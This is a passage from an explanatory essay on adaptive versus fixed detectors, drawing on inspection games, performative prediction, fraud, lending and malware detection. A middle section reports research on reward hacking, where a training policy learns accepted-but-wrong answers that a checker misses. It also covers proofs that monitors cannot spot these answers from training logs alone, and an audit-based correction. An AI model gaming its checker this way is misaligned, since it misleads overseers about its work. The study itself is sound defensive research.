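At these two rates, neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and specifically a *mixed* equilibrium because both sides randomize.

The contractor gains $100 by cheating undetected and loses $400 when caught. An inspection costs the client $50, and a catch is worth $1,000. With these values, the client inspects 20 percent of the time and the contractor cheats 5 percent of the time. If a larger penalty raises the contractor's loss to $900, the client inspects only 10 percent of the time, but the contractor still cheats 5 percent of the time.

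Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, drew this conclusion about crime and policing. He called the mistake of treating an opponent like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. The chance of meeting a police patrol depends on how many people speed, whereas carrying an umbrella doesn't change the chance of rain.

The learning model works in much the same way. The producer's advantage *b* fixes the catch rate, and the detector's ratio of forgetting to learning, *d*/*a*, strongly affects how common the defect is. The match isn't exact, because *b* also affects how common the defect is. A larger advantage forces the detector to maintain a higher catch rate, and to do that it needs more defects to learn from.

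Real inspections also miss some violations. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' model, an inspection catches a violator only with some probability. At equilibrium, halving that probability doubles both the inspection rate and the violation rate, as long as inspecting is still worth the cost and still deters violations.

### Why the equilibrium may be a poor forecast

There is good reason to doubt that real players end up at these rates, because at the equilibrium each player is indifferent between its options and has no incentive to choose them in exactly the right proportions. The economist John Harsanyi offered an answer in 1973. If each player's payoffs vary a little in ways the opponent can't see, every player can make a definite choice each time, and the choices will still look random from outside, in roughly the equilibrium proportions. This explains how the equilibrium could persist, but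 not how players would reach it.

Players who learn by copying whoever is doing better may never settle at the equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, studied large populations of citizens and inspectors who learn this way. The rates of crime and inspection circle the equilibrium forever without getting closer. Averaged over a full cycle, they equal the equilibrium rates, but at any given moment they can be far away. The cycles fade in the learning model above because it includes forgetting, which damps them by lowering a high catch rate more than a low one.

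In a small population, such as 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, chance eventually pushes one of the cycles to an extreme and a behavior disappears. It never returns, because nobody is left to copy. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated this 100,000 times for each setting. Crime nearly always died out when the penalty was either very large or barely above the gain from crime, and was most likely to take over at penalties in between. When inspectors were extremely scarce, low initial crime was dangerous because the inspectors stopped inspecting first, and everyone then turned to crime.

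I would not rely on the extinctions when thinking about detectors, because a programmer or spammer can reinvent a defect that nobody has made for years.

 Still, the warning about scarce inspectors resembles the long quiet period in the learning model, when a rare defect leaves the detector unprepared.

Laboratory evidence is more direct. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people play the game for money over 30 rounds. Half of them could steal from each other, and the other half could pay to inspect. A thief gained 5 points per theft. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it caught a thief. The penalty for a caught thief was 6 points in one half of the session and 25 in the other. Rauhut and Junker ran the experiment twice, first starting with the low penalty and then with the high one. The observed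 figures below are the ranges that held in the middle half of the rounds, for each experiment in turn.

| | Thefts predicted | Thefts observed | Inspections predicted | Inspections observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 50% | 54–66%, 64–72% | 83% | 48–56%, 54–64% |
| High penalty | 50% | 33–46%, 44–52% | 20% | 31–40%, 42–56% |

The higher penalty reduced inspections, as the theory predicts, but by much less than expected. It also reduced theft, which the theory predicts would not change. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, instead raised the reward inspectors received for catching a thief, in a test with 200 people. This reduced theft, as predicted, but also increased inspections, contrary to the theory. In both tests, people responded to their own incentives as well as the other side's.

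Rauhut and Junker then simulated players who learn from experience. When players always chose the better option, their average behavior matched the equilibrium, with large swings around it. Adding randomness to their choices reduced the swings and moved the averages away from the equilibrium. The simulation matched the human results best when about half of each decision was random. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) also found that people learn slowly in this game. A training algorithm reacts to reward far more consistently than a person in a laboratory, so the equilibrium might describe it better, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

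### Who moves first

An inspector who can commit to a strategy in advance may do much better than in equilibrium. In the example with the $400 loss, the contractor is indifferent when the client inspects 20 percent of the time. If the client credibly announces a rate of 21 percent, cheating loses money on average and should stop altogether. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) applies it to an inspector with a limited number of visits. If the inspector can commit to its equilibrium strategy, the other side obeys the rules as long as any visits remain.

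The inspector has to keep making visits that find nothing. The detector in the learning model can't do the equivalent, because its catch rate falls as soon as defects become rare.

Zrnic and colleagues showed that relative speed can decide which side leads, with the slower side leading. The faster side has time to settle on its best reply between the slower side's moves, so the slower side does best by choosing each move with that reply in mind. A detector that adapts more slowly than the producers (a proactive detector) therefore leads them, and one that adapts faster (a reactive detector) follows them.

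This gives two possible equilibria. At the detector's equilibrium, the detector uses the rule that makes the fewest serious errors after producers have adapted to it. At the producers' equilibrium, the producers make whatever serves them best after the detector has adapted to them. Zrnic and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, simple learning methods lead to one or the other, depending on which side adapts more slowly.

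A reactive detector has an easier task because it only has to refit its rule to the latest data. A proactive detector has to choose each rule before it is known how producers will respond. In the method that Zrnic and colleagues analyzed, it tries a slightly altered rule, leaves it in place while producers adjust, measures the resulting error and uses the result to choose its next rule. This can be slow, since their upper bound on the average excess error halves only when the detector makes 16 times as many rule changes.

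#### When both sides prefer the producer to lead

The detector does not always gain by leading. Zrnic and colleagues found ordinary prediction problems where both the detector and the producers do at least as well, and sometimes better, when the producers lead.

The simplest case is linear regression. The detector predicts an item's quality from its measurable features, and producers can shift those features by a limited distance without penalty and without changing the quality. If they shift by a distance *m* in the direction that raises their score, a detector that refits to the shifted data gives the features only 1/(1 + *m*²) of the weight that unshifted data would justify. The producers' average gain in score is then *m*/(1 + *m*²), in suitable units, which is largest when *m* is 1. Shifting further reduces their gain because the detector gives the features much less weight.

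If producers can shift by up to 2, the equations give the following results, which include a naive detector for comparison. The error is what the detector adds to the unavoidable noise.

| Detector | Weight on the features | Producers' shift | Added error | Producers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, ignores the producers' response | 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| Slow, allows for the producers' response | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
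| Fast | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Producers facing a slow detector take its rule as given and shift as far as they can. They shift less when the detector is fast, because a larger shift would hurt them at the next update. The detector can then rely more on the features, and both sides do better than they would if a slow but well-designed detector led. If producers can shift by no more than 1, the outcome is the same whether the detector leads or follows.

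Logistic regression, which sorts items into two classes, is closer to a spam filter. Here only the bad producers manipulate their features. Zrnic and colleagues proved that neither side does worse when the producers lead, and they simulated cases where both sides do better. The advantage was clear when producers could shift their features by up to 2 and at most half of the items were genuine, but it disappeared when the limit was 1 or when 90 percent of the items were genuine.

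These results cover only two simple kinds of model, and they assume that a fast detector always finds the right rule before the producers move again. If both sides want to lead, each may slow down to get the leading position, and Zrnic and colleagues point out that this could prevent any interaction at all.

#### Designing a slow detector

The largest gap in the table is between the two slow detectors. Neither changes after its release, but the one whose designers ignored the producers' response adds five times as much error as the other. Calling a detector static therefore leaves out an important fact about it, namely whether its designers expected producers to respond to it.

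In *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016) designed a slow detector in this way for systems such as water networks. A more sensitive alarm catches attacks earlier but goes off falsely more often. They chose the sensitivity that minimizes the combined harm from false alarms and attack damage, assuming that an attacker knows the setting and strikes at the worst moment. In their simulations, a timetable that made the alarm more sensitive in critical periods did better than a single setting. They call the timetable "adaptive", but the defender fixes it in advance, so it is static in the sense used here.

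### When repeated retraining settles

Owners often retrain a detector on the data collected since the last version. Researchers in *performative prediction*, the study of predictions that change the outcomes they predict, ask when retraining stops changing the rule. They call a rule *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same rule. In the regression example, the naive slow detector's rule becomes performatively stable after one retraining. Its weight drops from 1 to 0.2 and stays there under further retraining, while producers go on shifting by 2.

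Perdomo, Zrnic and two colleagues proved in 2020 that retraining converges if a quantity called ρ is below 1. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, set out the condition:

ρ = sensitivity × smoothness ÷ curvature

Sensitivity is how much the data change when the rule changes by one unit. Smoothness limits how much a change in the data can alter the direction in which training pushes the rule. Curvature measures how sharply the error rises as the rule moves away from the best fit. Each retraining then changes the rule by at most ρ times as much as the one before. If ρ is 0.5, the changes shrink at least a thousandfold in ten rounds. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the guarantee no longer holds if any of the assumptions fails.

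One of those assumptions is that a small change in the rule causes only a small change in the data. This assumption often fails when people act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo give the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a set level. In Wisconsin, researchers found that the likelihood of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

An extreme case shows how retraining can fail. Suppose a school helps every student whose predicted risk of dropping out is above 50 percent. The help always works, and students without it always drop out. If the model predicts a 100 percent risk for every student, everyone gets help and nobody drops out. After retraining on that result, the model predicts a risk of 0 percent, so nobody gets help and everyone drops out. The predictions then alternate between 0 and 100 percent forever.

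Retraining on all past data instead of only the latest batch reduces these swings. If the model predicts the average of every outcome so far, its predictions run 1, 0, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 and so on, approaching 0.5. Although no single prediction is stable here, Farina and Perdomo proved that a random mixture of the successive models is stable. Their result covers any learning method whose average error approaches that of the best fixed rule in hindsight, however the population responds. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, likewise found that retraining with data from earlier rounds converges faster and for more problems.

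A spam filter that learns only from last month's mail runs the same risk as the school. Once spammers abandon a blocked wording, it disappears from the new data. The filter then stops blocking it, and spammers can use it again. Keeping old examples can reduce *d*, the forgetting rate in the learning model.

Retraining can also be expensive. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their method finds a stable mixture in far fewer releases than earlier methods, which needed a number that grew as a power of the required accuracy. With theirs, each tenfold gain in accuracy adds roughly the same number of releases. The proof assumes that the error function has a simple bowl shape, which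 isn't the case when training large neural networks.

A detector is stable when retraining no longer changes its rule, but a stable rule may still let many defects through.

### Producers that keep inventing

So far the producer has had one form of hidden defect. With several forms, the undetected defect rate can be much higher, because the balance in the learning model applies to each form separately. If there are ten forms and learning about one doesn't help with the others, each settles at 0.8 percent of outputs. Together they make up 8 percent, and the undetected defect rate is about 6.8 percent, compared with 0.67 percent for a single form.

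Producers can also replace old forms with new ones. In that case a simple relation, known in the study of queues as Little's law, gives the average number of forms in circulation that the detector hasn't yet learned:

live undetected forms = forms invented per week × weeks needed to learn each one

Suppose spammers invent three new wordings a week and a filter takes two weeks to learn each. On any given day, the filter still misses the wordings from the past two weeks, which is six on average. If each makes up 0.1 percent of delivered mail, together they make up 0.6 percent. These long-run averages are the same even if the new wordings come in bursts.

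Suppose also that the filter learns every wording in circulation whenever its owner retrains it. A new wording then goes undetected, on average, for half the time between retrainings.

| Retraining | Average time to learn a wording | Live undetected wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 15 days | 6.4 |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 1.5 |
| Daily | 12 hours | 0.2 |
| Never | – | 156 after a year, and rising |

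Retraining more often helps a great deal, but spammers can cancel the benefit of halving the learning time by inventing new wordings twice as fast. They can also make each wording harder to learn by using it less. In the learning model, the catch rate for a new form that stays at 2 percent of outputs rises from zero to the threshold of one sixth in 23 rounds. At 1 percent this takes 71 rounds, and below 0.8 percent the catch rate never reaches the threshold, because the detector forgets as fast as it learns.

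The learning time also includes the wait before anyone reports the defect, which retraining doesn't shorten. If users take ten days to report a new wording, there are still between four and five live wordings even when the filter's owner retrains it every day.

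## What must a detector be told before it can learn what it misses?

The learning detector above could learn from its misses because somebody reported them. Without such reports, a detector's owner has only its log. The calendar company's test log records a pass for the code that shipped last month with the time-zone bug, just as it does for correct code. If the owner retrains the detector on that log, the detector learns to pass code with that bug.

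### Two worlds with the same record

Moya and colleagues proved three limits on what a monitor can do with such a log. They assumed the log contains every prompt, answer and verdict from training, plus the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients at each step. It lacks only independent information about which accepted answers are correct.

The monitor can't determine from the training record whether the checker has accepted any wrong answers. Suppose two worlds have the same checker, but every answer it accepts is correct in the first and some are wrong in the second. If training starts from the same policy in both worlds, with the same random choices, the policy writes the same first answer, the checker returns the same verdict, and the training algorithm makes the same update. The second answer is therefore the same too, as is every later step. Because the two records are identical,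 the monitor reaches the same conclusion in both worlds, so it either misses the errors in the second or raises a false alarm in the first. A longer record doesn't help, because the extra entries are also identical.

Even if the monitor is told that some accepted answers are wrong, it still can't reliably identify them. Swapping the labels in the world with errors, so that every correct accepted answer becomes wrong and every wrong one becomes correct, again leaves the record unchanged. Any judgment the monitor makes about an accepted answer is right in one of these two worlds and wrong in the other, so in at least one of them its chance of being wrong is 50 percent or more.

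The last limit is that a correction that is safe in one world does damage in its swapped twin. A safe correction makes accepted errors rarer without making correct answers rarer, but the errors of one world are the correct answers of the other. The same limit applies to a common training safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. The penalty restricts how far the policy moves but doesn't distinguish a good direction from a bad one.

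These are worst-case results. Moya and colleagues prove that no guarantee can hold for every possible truth consistent with the verdicts. They accept that a competent programmer who read the answers in the record might still spot a bug, because knowledge of the task eliminates some of those possibilities. But that programmer would be carrying out an audit, using knowledge of what the program is supposed to do that can't be learned from the verdicts.

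### Steering a policy with audits

Moya and colleagues then designed a correction that uses audits during training:

1. Select some accepted answers, and have a source that knows the truth mark each one as correct or as a hack (an accepted wrong answer).
2. From the hacks found, estimate the direction in which changing the policy's parameters makes hacks more likely fastest.
3. Remove the part of that direction that would also change the overall acceptance rate.
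4. Make the usual update toward higher reward, and also move the policy backward along what remains of the direction, by an amount proportional to a chosen strength λ.

Step 3 is included because the same parameters produce both hacks and correct answers, so suppressing one can suppress the other. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so if the correction doesn't change how fast the probability of acceptance grows, any probability it takes from hacks must go to correct answers.

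They proved a ceiling on the hacked share *q*:

*q* at time *t* ≤ *q* at the start × e^(−λκ*t*) + (*D* ÷ 4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκ*t*))

Here *D* is an upper limit on how hard the reward pushes toward hacks, and κ measures how much useful direction remains after step 3. The first term is what remains of the original problem, which shrinks over time, and the second comes from the reward's continued push toward hacks. With invented values of *q* = 50 percent at the start, λκ = 1 and *D* = 0.2, the ceiling falls to 7.2 percent by time 3 and then approaches 5 percent. Doubling λ halves the long-run ceiling.

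The bound needs strong assumptions. The audits must cover every hack the policy has any chance of producing, and κ must stay above zero throughout training. If the direction toward hacks were the same as the direction toward acceptance, no push would remain after step 3. The proof also assumes exact gradients, but real training has only noisy estimates.

Auditing every accepted answer is sufficient but not necessary. The correction still opposes hacks if the audited hacks point in roughly the same direction as the rest, and random selection is one way to achieve this on average. If each accepted answer has a one-in-four chance of an audit, each hack found counts four times in the estimate. The estimate is then right on average but noisier, and it leaves out answers that have no chance of being audited.

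On the digit-replacement task, where uncorrected training had left only 2.2 percent of answers correct, this procedure raised correctness from 30.5 to 97.2 percent when all accepted answers were audited. When a quarter of them were audited, correctness reached 95.2 percent, and the average number of audits per run fell from 292.6 to 72.0. Leaving out step 3 slowed progress but gave similar final results (98.4 and 96.1 percent). After five rounds of full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 65.6 percent without step 3 and 85.0 percent with it.

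Needing only 72 audits is impressive, but the task made auditing easy. The audits were never wrong, and hacks were so common at the start that the first audits found plenty of them. The hacks also relied on the same trick, so evidence against one was evidence against the others.

### Learning only from catches

Many detectors get no audits, and their owners retrain them on the defects they caught. To represent this in the learning model, replace the share of outputs whose hidden defect the detector misses, *x*(1 − *h*), with the share it catches, *xh*, multiplied by its remaining room for improvement, 1 − *h*:

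next *h* = *h* + *a* × *x* × *h* × (1 − *h*) − *d* × *h*

The long-run catch rate is still 16.7 percent, but learning now balances forgetting when *ax*(1 − *h*) = *d*, which gives:

*x* = (*d*/*a*) × *b* = 0.04 × 1.2 = 4.8 percent

When the detector heard about its misses, the figure was 0.8 percent. The undetected defect rate rises from 0.67 to 4.0 percent.

The defect is *b*/(*b* − 1) times as common as before, which is six times here. With *b* = 1.05 it would be 21 times. A low catch rate can restrain a producer that gains little from a defect, but it gives the detector few examples to learn from.

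The detector also approaches this balance extremely slowly. The table uses the same starting point as before.

| Round | Outputs with the hidden defect | Catch rate | Undetected defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| 20 | 15.0% | 17.1% | 12.8% |
| 70 | 0.7% | 16.4% | 0.6% |
| 132 | 14.8% | 17.0% | 12.6% |
| Long run | 4.8% | 16.7% | 4.0% |

The second peak is almost as high as the first. Close to the balance, each swing lasts about 100 rounds, and the swings take roughly 7,000 rounds to shrink by half. Over any realistic period, 4 percent is an average over large swings, so it is a poor guide to what customers will get next month.

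A blind spot, where *h* is exactly zero, is worse. The learning term is then zero however common the defect becomes and however fast the detector learns, because the detector never catches a first example to learn from. The defect grows by 20 percent a round and outnumbers good outputs within 16 rounds, just as it would with a static detector.

Auditing accepted outputs lets the detector begin to learn about a blind spot. If the owner also audits a random quarter of accepted outputs, and the detector learns as much from each miss found this way as it did in the original model, the long-run share of outputs with the defect falls from 4.8 to 1.9 percent.

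#### Looking where you have already found something

The model assumes that the detector examines every output equally closely. Inspectors with limited time must choose where to look, and if they rely on past catches, small differences can grow. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied a police officer who visits one of two districts each day, choosing each with probability proportional to the number of crimes already logged there. The log includes only crimes that the officer discovers. If a visit has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11 percent chance in the other, all patrols eventually go to the second. If the chances are equal, the long-run split is random and depends on the starting data, so the officer can't learn from the log that the districts are alike.

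Reports from residents reduce the distortion because they don't depend on where the officer went, but they don't remove it. The first district's fair share of patrols is 48 percent. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, it gets about 38 percent if residents' reports carry a tenth of the weight in the log, and 46 percent if they carry half.

A mathematical theory also covers learners that find out whether they were right after only one of their two possible verdicts. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) describes the example that gave the problem its name. Someone sorting apples finds out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it, and learns nothing about the apples they throw away.

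Suppose that one unknown type of output is defective and all others are sound. If the detector is told whether each output was defective, it can accept everything until the first defect, then reject that type, and make only one mistake. If it is told this only about the outputs it rejects, it learns nothing by accepting everything, so it has to reject some outputs that look sound in order to check them. Raman and colleagues proved that in the worst case the expected number of mistakes then grows with the square root of the number of outputs, so a hundred times as many outputs lead to about ten times as many mistakes.

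### How many audits it takes to find a defect

Random audits supply the missing information, but they find fewer defects as the detector improves. If the undetected defect rate is 0.67 percent, the chance that *n* random audits all find nothing is (1 − 0.0067)^*n*. A 95 percent chance of finding at least one defect therefore takes about 450 audits. The 72 audits that were enough in the digit task would give only a 38 percent chance.

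| Undetected defect rate | Average audits per defect found | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 25 | 73 |
| 0.67% | 150 | about 450 |
| 0.03% | 3,300 | about 10,000 |

The last row shows the low point that the original learning detector reached at round 53. With a fixed audit budget, halving the defect rate also halves the number of examples the detector gets.

An owner can get more from a limited audit budget by auditing suspicious outputs more often. The weighting that Moya and colleagues used allows for this, as long as the owner knows each output's chance of selection and every accepted output has some chance of being selected. But a defect found among outputs with a 1 percent chance counts as a hundred defects, so a single find can change the estimate greatly. Audits that take fewer resources may also be less reliable. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues,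 2026), a survey of roughly 150 ways of judging a robot's behavior, found that judgments become less credible as they take fewer resources and are made more often.

### Late and one-sided labels

Payment companies have dealt with these problems for years, because they usually find out about fraud they missed, but only late. They train their detectors on *labels*, which are verdicts on past transactions. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system with two classifiers, one trained on alerts that investigators have recently checked and the other on labels that arrive later. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes a similar pair, in which the second model is trained on escalated complaints, which often take much longer than an investigation. The quick labels cover transactions the detector flagged, so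 the company mostly has to wait to learn about the fraud it missed.

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports how long it took to block cards used fraudulently in one real system. Only 1 percent were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30 percent within a day, and most within a week to ten days.

A delay in receiving labels does limited harm by itself. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), if the delay depends on neither the detector's decision nor the true label, an estimate of the detector's accuracy is just out of date. The estimate becomes biased if the decision or the true label affects which labels arrive. For example, if cardholders never notice small fraudulent charges, the company will keep underestimating that kind of fraud no matter how long it waits.

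Even an unbiased audit covers only past transactions, so it can't establish by itself how many of today's are fraudulent. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proved this with another pair of indistinguishable worlds. The transactions a company approves today don't have labels yet. They are all sound in one world and all fraudulent in the other, but everything the company has observed so far is the same in both. To rely on old audits, the company has to assume some limit on how fast fraud can change.

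Deng subtracts that assumed change from the acceptable error rate. Suppose a company wants to approve a group of payments automatically if it can be 95 percent confident that no more than 2 percent are fraudulent. If its labels are current, 149 random audits that find no fraud are enough. If the fraud rate could have risen by 1 percentage point since the payments were labeled, the company needs 299. If the rate could have risen by 2 points, no number of clean audits is enough. In Deng's simulations, a company that wrongly assumed no change approved unsafe automation up to 99.96 percent of the time, compared with at most 4.06 percent when it assumed the right amount of change.

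Deng also simulated audits on public datasets of past transactions. When 20 percent of blockchain transactions were audited, the share that could safely be automated fell from 75.3 percent with immediate labels to 42.4 percent with labels delayed by seven time steps. More auditing did not always help, because audits use the same staff who review doubtful cases. For online payments, people had to review 27.0 percent of transactions when the audit rate was 5 percent, which left too little evidence for automation. They had to review 23.2 percent when the rate was 10 percent and 37.6 percent when it was 30 percent, because audits had become the main workload at the highest rate.

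Lenders have the opposite problem. They learn about their misses when loans they approved go bad, but they never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) calls this the selective-labels problem and cites a 2004 test by Crook and Banasik in which guessing the missing outcomes from accepted applicants worked only under narrow conditions.

A lender can approve some applicants at random to find out whether those it would normally reject would repay. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company making small loans in Spain, which approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66 percent went bad, meaning that the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. Of the 39,579 loans approved in the normal way, 39 percent went bad.

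Selection can't explain that whole gap. Even if all 18,047 rejected applications in Monedo's ordinary data had become bad loans, the overall bad rate would have been only 58 percent. The random sample must have differed in some other way, perhaps because it came from a different period.

A lender that tests its detector only on loans it approved still gets a distorted view of how well the detector works. In a simulation where Kozodoi and colleagues knew every outcome, they tested a scoring model on past approvals and estimated that about 1.4 percent of the loans it would approve would go bad. Among new applicants, about 21 percent of the loans it would approve went bad. Guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants improved the model only modestly, but it did more to improve estimates of how well the model worked. On Monedo's data, it cut the typical error in the estimated bad-loan rate from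 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points. The researchers could check those estimates only because Monedo had made the random loans, about 1,300 of which went bad.

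## What do comparisons outside language-model training show?

Updated detectors usually miss fewer defects than fixed ones. The gain depends on whether the producer is trying to evade the detector and whether anyone tells the detector's owner which defects it missed. In software testing, the producer isn't trying to evade detection.

### Tests that change while programmers don't evade

Neither rerunning the calendar company's old tests nor drawing new inputs at random improves the chance of finding a bug that escaped the last run. *Adaptive random testing* does, by using the inputs already tried to choose the next one. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, describe the original procedure:

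1. Generate several candidate inputs at random.
2. For each candidate, find the distance to the nearest input already tested.
3. Run the candidate with the largest distance and discard the others.

This works because a bug often makes neighboring inputs fail together. The time-zone bug, for example, affects only appointments around one night. If an input passes, its neighbors probably pass too, so a distant input is more likely to reveal a bug.

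The researchers planted errors in 12 numerical programs and used the original programs to check the outputs. In most cases the procedure needed 30 to 50 percent fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure.

A gain of 50 percent is also close to the most this approach can achieve. Suppose a bug affects 1 percent of appointment times, all consecutive. Random testing needs 100 tests on average to hit it. A tester who knows the size and shape of the failing region, but not its location, can space 100 tests evenly so that exactly one hits the bug, and will reach that test after about 50 on average. Chen and Merkel proved in 2008 that no method can do better without information about where the failures are.

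The record of past passes is useful here, unlike the training record that Moya and colleagues analyzed, because the researchers could check every pass against a correct program. The gain comes entirely from covering the inputs more evenly. The programs did not change, and the comparison was with random testing, not a fixed suite.

Real code changes between tests. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared automatically written tests that took the latest code change into account with tests that ignored it. They counted candidate catches, meaning tests that pass on the old version of the code and fail on the new one. Such a failure may come from a bug or from a change the programmer intended.

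Tests based on the old version alone produced a candidate catch for 3.6 percent of code changes, or 1.6 percent when the tests were generated to catch artificial bugs. The rate was 4.0 percent when a language model was given the change and treated it as a bug to expose. It rose to 7.9 percent when the model also inferred what the programmer was trying to do and listed ways that could go wrong. Most of the gain therefore came with the guess about what the new code was supposed to do, rather than with access to the change alone.

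A candidate catch is weak evidence of a bug, though. Engineers confirmed eight of the 41 candidates that Meta's team asked them about as bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. The team got these answers before it ran the tests that ignored the change, so the answers can't be used to compare how many real bugs each approach finds. All of the tests were also new, so the comparison doesn't measure how a test suite's ability to find bugs changes as it gets older.

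The threshold model leaves out the time engineers spent on the other 33 queries, since its detector never rejects a good output. Meta kept that time short by asking engineers only whether they had expected a particular change in behavior, which took them a few minutes at most to answer.

### What happens to a malware detector that nobody updates

Malware authors do have a reason to evade detection. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it, and as harmless if none did. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on later apps without updating the detectors.

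The table gives the results for the detector with the fewest misses. The last column converts them into an undetected defect rate for an imaginary app store where one submitted app in ten is malware.

| Apps tested | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged | Undetected defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 5.4% |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 6.7% |

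Without a detector, the undetected defect rate would be 10 percent, so by the last period the detector was reducing that rate by only about a third. False alarms became rarer over the same time, so a store that judged its detector by complaints from honest developers would have thought the detector was improving.

Performance dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022, and fell again in 2024. On an older dataset, the same kind of detector missed 22 percent of malware in the first year after training and 48 percent in the second, after which the miss rate leveled off at about 45 percent.

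These figures don't separate evasion from other changes. Android changed over the period, and so did the habits of honest developers. Some malware authors disguised their code, while others wrote new kinds of malware. A static detector can therefore lose much of its value even if few producers are responding to it.

### How much retraining restores

Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, measured how much retraining helps with a narrower task, telling one family of Android malware from another. They sorted samples from five families by date, split them into batches of 50, and tested all 20 pairings of a family that changed over time with a fixed set of samples from another.

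A neural network trained only on the oldest batch classified 82.5 percent of the test samples correctly over the whole period. Retraining on every batch raised this to 96.7 percent. Retraining only when a statistical check found that the samples had changed gave 94.8 percent, with more than 58 percent fewer retrainings. The check compares new samples with older ones, so it needs no labels, but the retraining does.

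The size of the gap is uncertain because the design favored each side in a different way. The researchers tuned every retrained model on the same samples they then tested it on, an advantage the frozen model had only in the first batch. But the design also helped the frozen model, because half of every test set was the same 20 samples from the comparison family and only the other half changed.

Labels were also plentiful, with 30 of every 50 samples in the changing family available for training. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested updating with far fewer labels, 50 to 400 new apps a month, on 858,859 apps from the same years as LAMDA. They compared two existing methods. One uses active learning, in which the owner chooses the new apps that seem most worth labeling. The other, CADE, looks for apps that lie far from the known groups.

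The table shows F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are high only if a detector finds most malware and raises few false alarms. All the detectors used features read from an app's code and settings without running the app.

| Detector | Apps close in time to the training data | Most distant years |
|---|---|---|
| Six frozen models | 89–92 | 28–36 |
| Active learning, 50 labels a month | 89 | 62 |
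| Active learning, 200 labels a month | 94 | 70 |
| CADE, 50 labels a month | 87 | 19 |
| CADE, 200 labels a month | 90 | 21 |

Active learning recovered more than half of the loss with only 50 labels a month, and using 200 a month added another eight points. CADE did worse than all six frozen models despite regular updates with fresh labels, so such updates aren't enough to make a detector good. This doesn't prove that updating did harm, because the underlying models differ. CADE scored 44 on LAMDA, though it had scored 89 on the older dataset in tests by Haque and colleagues.

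#### Updating on the latest year alone

Kamol and colleagues also compared three ways of updating a detector year by year. Their results are consistent with the role of forgetting in the learning model. The scores below are averages on the same 0–100 scale.

| Data used for each update | After the 2023 update | After the 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Latest year only | 73 | 32 |
| Latest year plus stored older examples | 78 | 75 |
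| All years so far | 88 | 91 |

The detector trained only on the latest year's data lost more than half of its score in two updates, likely because there was too little recent malware. LAMDA, which comes from the same app archive, has only 794 malicious apps from 2024 and 23 from 2025. The detector learned little about malware from so few examples, and the updates probably overwrote much of what it had learned before. Including a sample of old examples in the training data prevented most of the loss.

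This resembles the long quiet period in the learning model, when a detector gets worse because the defect has become rare. The shortage here has a different cause, since these apps were scarce in the archive but not necessarily in the world. A detector with access only to the archive can't distinguish the two cases.

### Producers that train against the detector

The malware datasets record what authors released, but not how they responded to any one detector. In two laboratory studies, researchers built both the producers and the detectors, so they could compare the same kind of producer against different detectors.

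The older comparison concerns image classifiers, which make mistakes when someone alters an image in ways too small for people to notice. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector to such a classifier to pick out altered images. They tested it on a mixture of altered and unaltered images, where guessing would be right about half the time.

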